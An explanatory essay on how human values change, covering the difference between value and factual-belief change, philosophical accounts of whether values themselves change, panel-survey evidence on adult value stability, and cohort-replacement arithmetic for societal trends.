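# How human values change, and how stable a value system should be

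## What counts as a change of values

Values are the things, such as honesty, family loyalty, equality or the beauty of a landscape, that a person or group treats as important for their own sake and uses to guide and judge conduct. A value system is the set of values someone holds and their order of priority. Both can change, for example when people grow up, convert, emigrate or have children, or when societies give up practices that earlier generations defended. Psychologists and sociologists study how these changes happen. Philosophers ask which changes are improvements and whether anyone has good reason to resist them.

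Value change here means a lasting change in what someone values for its own sake, or in how they prioritize those things. A change in factual belief does not count. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, as the history of American opinion on interracial marriage shows.

### A law that lost its supporters

In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down laws against interracial marriage in Loving v. Virginia. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that over 40 percent of US adults still supported such a law five years later. *Most Americans are now opposed to laws against interracial marriage* (LSE, 2015) puts the figure at 36 percent, falling to under 10 percent by 2002. At about that time the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, dropped the question because so few people still favoured a ban.

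A person could have stopped supporting the ban on interracial marriage in at least four ways. She might have believed that the children of mixed marriages grew up unhappy, then learned that they do not. Her factual belief changed, but she cares about children as she did before. Or she might have wanted to keep the races apart and concluded that family pressure did this better than a law, which is a new means to an old end. Or she might have always thought that adults should choose their own spouses, but only later considered the case of a Black woman and a white man and realized that her principle covered it. That is a new application of an old value. The fourth way, and the only one of these that is a change of values, is that she had cared about racial separation for its own sake and then stopped caring, or came to rank equality above it.

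All four give the same answer to an interviewer. They would answer other questions differently, and some evidence suggests that they did. Smith (2001), in *Intergroup Relations in a Diverse Society*, found that 32 percent of non-Black respondents in 2000 objected to a close relative marrying a Black person, a far larger share than still wanted a ban. So many people who rejected the law still minded the marriages. Some may have switched to another way of discouraging them, while others may have kept the old preference but ranked liberty above it.

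A difference in question wording can also look like a change in values. In 1989, General Social Survey interviewers asked about marriages between Blacks and whites in two ways. When asked whether the law should forbid such marriages (*forbdmar*), 88 of the 473 people who gave a definite answer (19 percent) said yes. When asked whether the law should allow them (*allowmar*), 145 of 456 (32 percent) said no. The two wordings produced results 13 points apart in the same year, with no change in anyone's values.

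In *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century*, the sociologist Bobo (2001) warns against inferring a general change in prejudice from any one survey question, but he describes the broader trend among white Americans as a change in fundamental norms. In the early 1940s, 68 percent of them wanted separate schools for Black and white children; by 1995, 96 percent wanted the same schools for both. Support for equal treatment on buses and in jobs also grew. The breadth of the trend makes Bobo's reading more plausible, since a discovery about the children of mixed marriages, for example, would hardly change anyone's mind about buses. But a change in factual beliefs could still explain the trend, because the false belief that Black people were innately inferior could have supported all of the earlier views.

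### A test, and where it gives out

We can settle most cases by imagining that a person's earlier self had time to think and knew every fact her later self accepts, but still cared about the same things for their own sake. If the earlier self would then reach the new verdict, her values have not changed, but if she would still support the ban, they have. The woman who worried about children would change her mind once she had the facts, as would the one who learns that statutes achieve little. The man with the principle of free choice would change his once he thought the case through. The committed separatist would still support the ban, so her values have changed.

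The test gives no clear result when the old value does not settle the new case. Suppose that a man in 1960 sincerely believed in equality before the law and also supported the ban on interracial marriage, because it bound both races alike. By 1975 he thinks equality requires the law to ignore race altogether when people marry. Given the facts and time to think, his 1960 self might have reached the same view. He might equally have gone on believing that equality only requires the law to restrict both races alike, and no fact he lacked decides between the two readings. His change can be described either as finally applying his old value properly or as replacing it with another of the same name.

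### Real change and mere unfolding

The same puzzle arises over a whole life. Values that look new in an adult may have been present since childhood, with nothing yet to bring them out. If that were true of every value, growing up would reveal people's values without really changing them. To show that values are malleable, we therefore have to show that they could have developed differently, not just that adults and children care about different things.

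Suppose a woman understands honesty as never knowingly saying anything false, and later decides that it is also dishonest to mislead people with carefully chosen truths. She could have refined the idea in other ways. She might have decided that white lies are harmless and don't count as dishonest, or that what matters is whether a person tells the truth gladly or from duty, or she might have worried about how far one must go to correct someone else's mistaken impression. If those refinements were also open to her, her earlier value did not contain the later one, and she changed her value rather than discovering what it already meant.

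A defender of latent values can reply that one of the refinements was in the person from the start, but observers could not tell which. This reply adds something unobservable and predicts nothing. A child who hates violence may grow into a pacifist or a firm believer in strong policing, and the defender will say of either outcome that it was there already. The reply also fits badly with new situations. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) mentions the mechanical ventilator, which helped bring about the notion of brain death and new norms for treating the nearly dead. It is hard to see how anyone in 1850 could have held a latent view about a patient whose breathing depended on a machine that nobody had imagined.

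One can also, more subtly, treat values as fixed by attributing each apparent change to a deeper value that stayed the same, but the flaw in this explanation is that it fits any change. On this view, a man who comes to love choral singing at fifty always valued pleasure and has only found another source of it. But if "pleasure" equally covers anything else he might have taken up, it doesn't help predict what he will do next.

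The requirement that a change could have gone otherwise can't be taken literally if everything that happens is inevitable, because no change would meet it. It has to mean that the same earlier values, combined with different experiences, would have led to different values. Even this milder requirement seems too strict as a definition. Nearly every adolescent comes to care about romantic love, more or less whatever happens, and this is a value change by the definition given earlier because the adolescent values something the child did not. The requirement is more useful as a measure of how many ways a value system could still develop. It does not settle whether the path someone actually took was legitimate.

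### Explaining a change and judging it

A descriptive account of value change, as van de Poel uses the term, explains why people came to value different things. A normative account addresses whether the change was desirable, or whether moral values themselves can change.

Even descriptive accounts start from different ideas of what a value is. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as beliefs about desirable ends or behaviour that apply across situations, guide choices and are ranked by importance. He counts ten basic values and takes them to be universal, so on his theory people can reorder the ten but no new value can appear. Many sociologists instead locate values in a society, as shared ideas of the good that each member has to reckon with. A society can then have a value that few of its members privately endorse. Van de Poel takes an example from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri.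 In Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, surveys find low support for female genital cutting, yet the practice is widespread because people think that others approve of it. If they learned otherwise, this new factual belief might cause the social value to collapse without a change in anyone's personal values.

Van de Poel's main case is the contraceptive pill, which was introduced in the Netherlands in the early 1960s. In his account, private sexual values had begun to loosen before the pill arrived, while the dominant public morality had not, although commentators often credit the pill with transforming Dutch sexual morality. General practitioners had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed, and they did not want to add to the number of abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same concern became a reason to prescribe it, and the doctors did not have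 to change their values. Women could also take it for reasons unconnected with casual sex, which made it less of a taboo, and by 1976 about 40 percent of Dutch women used it.

Someone can accept that explanation and still welcome the change in morality, regret it, find it morally neutral, or be unsure what to think. Van de Poel concludes that explaining a moral change and evaluating it are largely independent, although people's reasons for changing may be good or bad and so affect the evaluation. He also doubts that the pill altered what is morally acceptable. People's views changed, and probably their desires, but he sees no obvious factor that would make the same conduct wrong before and acceptable after. Reliable contraception might be such a factor, if part of what was wrong with casual sex was the risk of an unwanted child. In that case, the pill would have changed which acts are acceptable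 without changing the underlying value, concern for the child.

### Can the valuable itself change?

In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Raz (2001) argues that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. Opera began in an identifiable period, and understanding what an opera is requires knowing something of what makes a good one, such as words and music that enrich each other. Raz infers that the excellence peculiar to opera is no older than opera itself. He finds it strange to suppose that Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had been there unnoticed. He thinks the same of intimate friendship, because a society shapes the feelings and actions that belong to it.

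He exempts four classes of value from this claim: pure sensory pleasure, the beauty of natural things such as sunsets, many "enabling" values such as freedom, and the value of people themselves. Moral values often fall into the last two classes. Values in these two classes still depend on social practices for much of their point, since freedom would be pointless if there were nothing worth choosing.

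Some values cannot exist without a practice, but a practice never guarantees that what people admire is good. The practices that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible. Once a value exists, it applies everywhere and can outlive the practice, as the excellence of Greek tragedy has done. This view therefore differs from relativism, which holds that things are valuable only in or for the societies that value them.

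Raz does not discuss interracial marriage, but his scheme separates two kinds of value in the case. He lists marriage between partners who choose each other among the forms that social practices have created, so the goods specific to it arose at some point in history. He classes justice mainly with the enabling values, because denying people justice denies them worthwhile options. It follows that barring a couple from marriage because of race was unjust before Americans recognized it, and that the change in what they valued between 1972 and 2002 did not alter that wrong.

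Raz raises the objection that practices may give people access to values without creating them. On that view, the excellence of opera is timeless, but audiences needed opera houses and some training to appreciate it. His answer relies heavily on how people ordinarily think about art and friendship, so someone willing to revise that thinking can reject it.

Raz's account of gradual change is useful either way. Sometimes people come to like a variant of the accepted standard, and it spreads. At other times a practice allows two interpretations of a value, neither better than the other, until one wins general acceptance and becomes the new standard. Raz argues this only for cultural values, but the man who reinterpreted equality between 1960 and 1975 seems to fit it too.

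### What moral claims are about

Whether the ban was unjust before most people thought so depends on what a claim of injustice is about. This is a question for metaethics, the study of the nature of moral claims. Three positions matter for what follows.

Realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, the ban was unjust in 1950 and would have been even if everyone alive had approved of it. A change in people's values can therefore bring them closer to the truth or take them further from it, but on most versions of realism the basic moral facts don't change. Van de Poel credits realism with providing a firm standard for judging value change and with making sense of the way people treat values as more than opinion. Realists have more trouble explaining how anyone learns these facts, why knowing them should move a person to act, and why moral disagreement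 persists.

On ideal-attitude views, value depends on what people would want under good conditions. Philosophers have proposed conditions such as full information, ignorance of one's own place in society, or reflection on which desires one wants to have, as when a smoker wishes he did not want a cigarette. The ban was unjust if people in those conditions would reject it. These views tie value to motivation without counting every passing desire. But nobody is in the ideal conditions, so it is hard to know what one would want there, and choosing the conditions already takes a value judgement. The philosopher Graham Oddie, whom van de Poel discusses, studied one procedure in which people who care about each other revise their desires to take account of everyone else's. Under fairly mild assumptions, the group comes to share the same desires. But if the group includes one complete egoist, who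 cares only for himself, everyone else may end up adopting his desires.

Expressivists deny that moral claims describe facts or hypothetical wants. They think someone who calls the ban unjust is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval or a commitment to oppose laws of that kind, rather than reporting that she has it. This easily explains why moral opinions move people to act. It is harder for expressivists to explain a sentence like "if the ban was unjust, the state owes these couples compensation", which a person can assert while undecided about the ban and so without disapproving of it. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, among others, have built elaborate theories to deal with such sentences. For an expressivist, saying that American opinion improved after 1972 is itself taking a moral stand. On this view, people can use some of their attitudes to criticise others, but they cannot judge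 them from a standpoint independent of them all.

### Two questions to keep apart

We can learn how values change from surveys, experiments and history, but how stable they should be is a separate question about reasons. Even if most adults kept their values for life, they might not be right to, and even if people's values shifted with the people around them, a person might still have good reasons to try to keep hers. The evidence still has to come first, because the effort it takes to keep or revise a value depends on how much values change when nobody is trying to do either.

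## How much values change within an adult life

Many people think that young people want fun and old people are conservative. Any such difference could arise because each person's values change a good deal between twenty and seventy, or because generations grew up in different circumstances and kept the values they started with. To find out which, researchers have to measure the same people's values with the same questions for years.

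### Measuring values

Schwartz's ten value types are the most widely used framework for studying values, according to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022). Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and excitement) are the openness to change values. Security, conformity and tradition, the conservation values, lie opposite them and favour keeping things as they are. Power and achievement, the self-enhancement values, lie opposite universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) and benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), the self-transcendence values. Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Someone who ranks a value high tends to rank its neighbours high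 and opposite values low.

In the Dutch surveys discussed below, people rate about three dozen phrases, such as "a world at peace" or "an exciting life", as guiding principles in their lives, from 1 (extremely unimportant) to 7 (extremely important). Some people give nearly everything a 6 or a 7, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings. The adjusted scores measure how important each value is to her relative to the others. If everything becomes more important to her by the same amount, her scores don't change, but if only security becomes more important, her scores for the other nine values fall slightly, even though she cares about them as much as before.

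### Why researchers return to the same people

*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a single survey in which the psychologist Andrés Gvirtz and colleagues analysed the answers of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. Older participants put more weight on conservation, and younger ones put more on openness and self-enhancement. A computer model using twenty answers could pick the older of two people at least twenty years apart about 80 percent of the time. Within one value type, conformity, older people cared more about respect but less about behaving properly.

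But Gvirtz and colleagues surveyed each person only once. People now in their sixties grew up in a different society and economy, and a single survey cannot separate the effects of that upbringing from the effects of age.

Schwartz had proposed that hedonism declines with age. Leijen and colleagues followed Dutch adults for twelve years and found that each generation's concern with pleasure and comfort stayed about the same, although the younger generations cared about them much more than the oldest did. In this sample, the apparent effect of ageing seems to have been a difference between generations.

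Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, show which people changed their answers and whether the change lasted. They cannot fully separate the effects of age, birth year and current events, because a person's age is always the current year minus her year of birth. If panel members who were forty in 2008 care more about security by 2018, the cause may be aging or a financial crisis that affected everyone.

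### Wobbling and moving

Kiley and Vaisey built two models of what it can mean when a person's answer changes. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a stable baseline. The news or a bad week may move an answer up or down, but later answers return to the baseline. In the active updating model, the change carries over, and the person's current view becomes the starting point for the next one.

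Suppose Ana and Ben both answer 3 on a seven-point scale in 2006 and 5 in 2008, but in 2010 Ana answers 3 and Ben answers 5. Because their first two answers were identical, each model makes the same 2010 prediction for both. If people have settled dispositions, our best estimate of someone's baseline is the average of their answers so far, so we should expect a 4. If people update, we should expect a 5, and the 2006 answer no longer helps predict the next one.

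Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, and E(y₃) is the expected third answer. The constant α accounts for any shift shared by the whole sample. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and would be zero if people answered at random. φ is the weight given to the second answer, and 1 − φ is the weight given to the first. With α at 0 and β at 1, the prediction for anyone who answered 3 and then 5 is 3 + 2φ, which is 4 when φ is 0.5 and 5 when φ is 1.

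Neither Ana's answers nor Ben's are much evidence by themselves, although Ana's look like a return to a baseline and Ben's look like an update. If both had a baseline of 4 and their answers varied randomly by a point either way, 3, 5, 3 and 3, 5, 5 would be equally likely. We need to know how common each pattern is among people who moved from 3 to 5. If they split evenly between the two patterns, their average third answer is 4 and φ is 0.5. If nearly all of them follow Ben's pattern, the average is close to 5 and φ is close to 1.

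### The American panels

Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation to 183 General Social Survey questions that the same adults answered three times over four years, in panels running between 2006 and 2014. The questions cover attitudes and habits such as churchgoing, and few directly measure what people value for its own sake. For 75 of the questions, about 40 percent, letting φ differ from 0.5 did not improve the model enough to justify it, so those questions showed no sign of updating. Across all 183 questions, most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

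For example, interviewers asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been varying around a fixed baseline, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the 18 extra people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

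That count is probably too low. Suppose 37 people had changed their minds for good and the other 220 were wobbling. Half of the 220 would have repeated the new answer by chance, and those 110 plus the 37 also make 147. Still, 37 people are only 1.6 percent of the sample, and this question had a φ of 0.62, higher than at least three-quarters of the others. By their method, Kiley and Vaisey find lasting change in under 1 percent of the sample for most questions and in no more than 5 percent for any. Even if we double those figures, few people changed for good on any one question in the four years.

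All six questions about gay rights were among the exceptions, showing updating at a time when leading politicians were changing sides on gay marriage. National opinion on legalizing marijuana had also shifted a great deal, but the panels showed only weak updating on that question. Party membership, churchgoing and gun ownership showed more lasting change than private opinions did. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that outside supports help such changes last. For example, a man who starts going to church makes friends there, which gives him a reason to keep going.

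Some of the updating had little to do with values. The highest φ was for a question about confidence in the leaders of the federal executive branch. It reached 0.95 in the panel that ran from 2008 to 2012, because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first and second interviews. A Republican who lost confidence in the executive branch then, and did not regain it, may have wanted the same things from a president as before.

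Age made a clear difference for only 22 of the 108 questions that showed any updating. On several of these, including whether most people can be trusted and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, respondents showed no sign of updating after age 30. But on eight questions, older respondents updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people do not have to think about until middle age.

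A person can have a settled disposition without a firm conviction. People gave inconsistent answers about how much the government should spend on particular programmes, but in the model, even someone who answers almost at random has a baseline to which she returns.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of the answers. One person's answers of 3, 3, 5 tell us very little about φ, but they become useful if we ask which answer differs from the other two. If people fluctuate around a baseline, the differing answer is equally likely to come first, second or third, whereas if shifts last, it comes first or last more often, as Ben's 3 did.

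Analysing the three panels separately gave 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of these and the updating model in 16 percent, while the rest were inconclusive. Among the questions that appeared in all three panels, the settled model fitted better every time for 69. The updating model did so for only three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun in the home. The gun question is a good check on the method because a gun, once bought, stays in the home until its owner gets rid of it.

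Results for another 58 questions favoured each model at least once. Vaisey and Kiley think that on some of these, such as churchgoing and prayer, people change permanently, but too few at a time for the change to show up in every panel. A "settled" result may therefore mean only that a sample of this size contained too few changes to detect.

### Longer panels and smaller disagreements

Four years is a short time in which to detect a change in values. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. Some of the measures covered more than thirty years. The model fits a sloping line for each person instead of a flat baseline, which allows for slow drift in one direction while individual answers scatter around the line.

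Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that 297 of the 428 measures favoured Lersch's model of lasting change, and 112 favoured settled dispositions. None favoured the step-by-step updating that Kiley and Vaisey had tested. These results look like the reverse of the American ones, but the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a seven-point question with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about a tenth of a point. A person who kept drifting one way at that rate from age 20 to age 70 would finish about a third of a standard deviation from where she began.

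Edelmann and colleagues argue that the dispute came from sorting questions into those that showed change and those that did not. A question counts as showing change if researchers can detect any lasting change at all, and detection depends on how many people they ask, for how long, and how many answers they offer. Kiley and Vaisey had themselves found some updating on about 60 percent of their questions. Edelmann and colleagues think it is better to ask how much people change compared with how much they differed from one another to begin with.

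To answer it, Edelmann and colleagues pooled the American and the longer panels, which gave them 609 questions from seven surveys. They fitted a sloping line to each person's answers, as Lersch had, and divided the variation in the answers into three parts. The first is the difference in height between people's lines, because some people are steadily more religious or trusting than others. The second is the difference in slope, which represents lasting change during the study. The third is the scatter around the lines, which includes passing moods and mistakes.

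Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55 to 70 percent of the variation, lasting change for 3 to 8 percent, and scatter for 22 to 37 percent. Excluding scatter, lasting change made up a median of 9.4 percent of the variation and never more than 26 percent. It was smallest for questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties, and largest for questions about particular leaders, life satisfaction and personal finances, where what people were judging had often changed. The newest version of the study, which covers 610 questions, also finds that individual change is common but does not explain a large share of the systematic variation.

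Another test is whether knowing how someone's answers have drifted helps predict her next answer. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, tested this with a British panel and found that on several questions, knowing the drift added little to predictions based on the person's stable level.

The stable differences reflect everything that happened to people before the panel began, so these shares don't compare childhood with adulthood. For a woman who joined at 68, these differences include the effects of her whole working life and any changes in her values during it. The shares also depend on how long a study lasts. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped the last interview from each panel, the share due to lasting change usually fell, so a fifty-year panel would probably show a larger share.

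Edelmann and colleagues also compared Americans with and without a college degree. Lasting change played a smaller part among graduates on more than 80 percent of the General Social Survey questions. The share of lasting change in whether people call themselves liberal or conservative was almost four times as large among those without a degree. The researchers suggest that college may fix people's outlook rather than leave them more open to new information, as one might have expected. Most of the differences were small, however, and people who go to college may already have had more definite opinions.

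### How noise passes for change

The scatter in these studies is several times larger than the lasting change, and an experiment on moral judgement suggests how much scatter can arise without any change in values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children depended on them, how many years a transplant would add to their lives, and how much they used to drink. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, shuffled so that people would not recognize them.

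The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions answered the same pair differently from their usual choice between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features were more evenly divided. The study took at most about two weeks.

Even the low end of that range can produce a good deal of apparent change. Someone who gives her usual answer 94 percent of the time will contradict herself in about 11 percent of pairs of interviews (2 × 0.94 × 0.06). On the abortion question, 257 of 2,259 people (also 11 percent) switched answers between the first interview and the second. The tasks differ, so the match is partly luck, but it shows that a survey could record that much switching even if nobody's values had changed.

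Some of the kidney judgements seemed to shift in a more orderly way. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had learned through practice what they cared about, or perhaps because they were tired of the task. The researchers raise this as a problem for training AI systems on people's moral choices, because a system should follow a considered change of mind and ignore a lapse of attention, but the choices alone do not show which has occurred.

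Noise makes counts of switches exaggerate lasting change, but it tends to make φ understate it. Suppose everyone's shifts are permanent, but people sometimes misread the question or tick the wrong box. The second answer is then an imperfect guide to the person's view at the time, so the first answer adds some information, and φ falls below 1 even though nobody has returned to a baseline. Answers to questions about values are likely to be noisier than most. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, which covers panels in seven countries, reports high reliability for factual questions and much lower reliability when people assess themselves.

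### Schwartz's values over twelve years

Leijen and colleagues analysed data from 1,599 members of the Dutch panel, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered direct questions about their values in all seven rounds between 2008 and 2020. The questionnaire covered all of Schwartz's ten value types except tradition.

They first compared each person's rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.61. Baby boomers' rankings were the most stable, at 0.64. The least stable were those of Millennials, who were in their teens and twenties in 2008, at 0.48.

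They also checked whether people who ranked a value higher than others did in one round still did so later. The average correlation was 0.53 between one round and the next, and 0.44 between the first round and the last. If each round's answers depended only on those of the round before, as in the updating model, six steps at 0.53 would leave a correlation of only about 0.02 after twelve years. The actual correlation was far higher, so most of the instability from one round to the next must have been temporary. But it did fall from 0.53 to 0.44, which suggests that some people had changed for good.

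Most of the change in average priorities came from the Millennials. Benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security became more important to them, while stimulation and power became less so. Generation X and the baby boomers changed less, and the oldest generation hardly at all. Hedonism, achievement and conformity held steady in every generation. Only 106 of the participants were Millennials, however, so the evidence is weakest for the group that changed most.

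Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed the same panel and reached a different conclusion. They objected that Leijen and colleagues had kept only people who never missed a round, about a quarter of those who answered in 2008, and that people with strong social values may be more willing to stay in a panel. Their own analysis included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had fully answered the values questions at least once. They stopped at 2019 to avoid the pandemic and accounted for the state of the economy.

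Smallenbroek and Stanciu found few differences between generations, except that older generations valued hedonism less. Within individuals, they found that values changed at every age, fastest in early adulthood. Universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or 0.2 a decade, roughly three times the average drift in Lersch's data. Achievement became less important over time, whereas Leijen and colleagues had found no change in it.

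Part of this disagreement may come from how the two teams grouped the phrases. Leijen and colleagues measured power only by "social recognition", and found that power declined, most of all among the young. Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted the same phrase towards achievement, and found that achievement declined. Both teams may have detected that people care less about recognition as they get older, but given this change different names. Conclusions about broad trends, such as the rise of universalism, are safer because both analyses reached them with somewhat different sets of phrases.

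Smallenbroek and Stanciu also report that about half of the variation in people's scores lies within individuals. Most of this is again scatter rather than steady change. When they allowed each person their own rate of change over time, those rates explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* found that value change also slowed with age in two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years. Over time, people cared less about self-enhancement and more about conservation and self-transcendence. The popular picture of ageing is therefore partly right, though most of the change comes early, and at least in the Netherlands people do not seem to value pleasure less as they age.

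### What sets off a lasting change

Marriage, parenthood and a first job seem likely to change people's values, and several studies have found shifts after events such as migration or having children. The evidence that such events change political views is weaker. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) used 40 questions about political beliefs and preferences from household surveys in three countries. It compared people who went through one of six changes in family or working life with people who did not, to see whether their answers diverged afterwards. These events had no substantive influence on people's politics, at whatever age they happened. New parents might still come to care more about security, for example, without changing their view of taxes.

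Public events may have a larger effect, at least on the young. In a 2025 working paper, *Generational Imprinting*, Keskintürk studied white Americans' views of the police before and after the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Democrats and independents turned sharply against the police, the young much more than the old. By 2024 the change had persisted among younger people but was fading among older ones.

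A change of mind about a particular issue could also lead to a change of values. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) tested this with 1,044 people followed from 2008 to 2020. The researchers compared each person with their own usual level on every measure. This let them test whether someone who valued, say, universalism more than usual in one round was more favourable than usual to income equality in the next, and whether views on income equality also influenced later values.

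They found small effects in both directions, with values generally affecting attitudes more than the reverse. The links were most common for attitudes to marriage and income equality, and least common for attitudes to foreigners and euthanasia. The researchers describe these effects as causal, but the order of events alone doesn't establish causation. A divorce, for example, might change a man's attitude to marriage within months and his values over several years, making it look as though the attitude had changed the values. Still, the result counts against the view that opinions always follow from fixed values.

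### What panels cannot show

A panel has to repeat its questions word for word, so it can miss a change in what the words mean to people. The woman who came to think that misleading truths are dishonest might have rated honesty a 7 both before and after. Respondents also can't report a value that the questionnaire leaves out.

φ can also miss a change that everyone makes together. If every respondent moved one point towards accepting gay marriage, the whole shift would appear in α and φ would stay the same. Vaisey and Kiley's later models do allow the average to move, and for most questions they found that a model with no movement at all fitted acceptably. But those models cover only four years at a time, and a slow shared drift could still add up over a lifetime.

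Rare conversions are even harder to detect. If two people in a panel of 2,000 undergo a religious conversion, the averages will be nearly the same as if nobody had, although those two people's lives may have changed completely. An average drift of 0.07 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in twenty moved by 1.4 and the rest didn't change. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey used simulated data in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data to Understand Individual Belief Change* (2025) to work out how many people could have changed, by how much, and which ones, given a set of answers. They advise researchers to check what range of alternatives their data allow before making claims about individuals.

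The people in these studies also lived through fairly ordinary times in rich countries, and those whose lives were most disrupted were perhaps the least likely to keep answering surveys. Vaisey and Kiley say that a settled attitude could still change permanently if circumstances changed. Schwartz lists war, famine and economic crisis among the things that can change an adult's values, but the panels offer little chance to test this apart from the 2008 financial crisis.

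The largest gap in this evidence is childhood. The General Social Survey starts at 18 and the Dutch panel at 16, and by then people already hold stable views on many of the subjects in these questionnaires. Studies of children find that their values become more stable as they grow, so values may well change most in the years before adult panels begin. If so, a society's values could change a great deal even if hardly any adults changed theirs, because older generations die and younger ones with different values take their place (cohort replacement).

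## How the values of whole societies change

Researchers can work out how much of a trend comes from cohort replacement and how much from change among people born in the same years. The calculation does not explain why younger generations differ from older ones, and social scientists have proposed several rival explanations.

### Splitting a trend in two

Take a society with two cohorts, or groups of people born in the same span of years. Over some period the older cohort shrinks from 60 to 40 percent of the population, and its approval of a practice rises from 30 to 34 percent. The younger cohort grows from 40 to 60 percent, and its approval rises from 70 to 74 percent. The average at each date is:

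Start: (0.6 × 30) + (0.4 × 70) = 46 percent

End: (0.4 × 34) + (0.6 × 74) = 58 percent

Neither cohort moved by more than 4 points, yet the society moved by 12. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955), gave a general way to divide up such a change:

ΔA = Σ āⱼΔsⱼ + Σ s̄ⱼΔaⱼ

A is the average approval across the whole society, sⱼ is the share of the population in cohort j, and aⱼ is that cohort's approval. Δ means the change between the two dates, and a bar means the average across them. The first sum is the replacement part and the second is the within-cohort part.

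Replacement: (32 × −0.2) + (72 × 0.2) = 8 points

Within cohorts: (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 4) = 4 points

The bars matter when cohorts change at different speeds. Suppose the older cohort had stayed at 30 percent while the younger rose from 70 to 80. The society would have gained 14 points. If we used only the starting figures as weights, we would credit 8 points to replacement and 4 to change within cohorts. The other 2 would come from the younger cohort growing and changing its views at the same time. Average weights split these 2 points equally, which is convenient but arbitrary.

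The within-cohort part also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. A 4-point rise could mean that 4 people in 100 came to approve, or that 14 did while 10 others stopped approving. Approval could even rise without anyone changing their mind, if opponents died sooner than supporters of the same age or if immigrants who already approved joined the cohort.

The lecture slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey, 2023) attribute about 85 percent of the decline in American support for banning interracial marriage to cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Vaisey concludes that most cultural change today happens this way, with gay rights as a possible exception.

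Simple arithmetic supports him on the exception. If people are adults from 18 to about 80, roughly 1.6 percent of the adult population turns over each year, or about 40 percent in 25 years. Gallup found that support among Americans for recognizing same-sex marriages rose 43 points in 25 years, from 27 percent in 1996 to 70 percent in 2021. Many people must have changed their answer, because replacement alone would fall short even if everyone who died had been an opponent and everyone who came of age was a supporter, and the real gap between old and young was much smaller.

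### Three causes and two clocks

The arithmetic above needs no assumptions, but it does not identify causes, which could be of three kinds. Age effects come from growing older, period effects come from events that affect everyone alive at the time, and cohort effects come from what a generation experienced when young. Repeated surveys, like panels, cannot fully separate the three, because a person's age is determined by the survey year and the year of birth.

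Suppose surveys show that approval is half a point higher for each later year of birth, and that each cohort's approval stays flat as the years pass. One explanation is that people form their view in youth and keep it. Another is that each year of ageing lowers a person's approval by half a point, while each calendar year raises everyone's by half a point. Within a cohort the two effects cancel exactly, and at any one date the old approve less than the young. In symbols, with C for birth year, P for the current year and A for age:

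0.5C = 0.5(P − A) = 0.5P − 0.5A

No survey, however large, could distinguish between the two explanations. If the push from current events stopped, nothing would change within cohorts under the first explanation, but under the second, everyone would start to drift back as they aged.

This also affects how we read the replacement part, which is large in the earlier example because the young approve so much more than the old. Some of that gap might be due to youth itself. Vaisey lists as an open question whether cohort differences are really developmental.

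Age, period and cohort effects are impossible to separate only when they are straight-line trends. If opinion jumps in one year at every age, that is good evidence of a period effect. If approval rises sharply for people born after 1945 and stays high as they age, the natural explanation is a cohort effect. To separate steady trends, researchers have to add an assumption. One common model, which Vaisey describes, lets opinion follow a curve with age and treats period and cohort effects as random draws scattered around zero. This makes the calculation possible, but a steady historical trend doesn't look like scatter around zero. In *Another 'Futile Quest'?* (2014), Andrew Bell and Kelvyn Jones ran this model on simulated data with trends they had chosen, and found that it could attribute a trend to the wrong cause.

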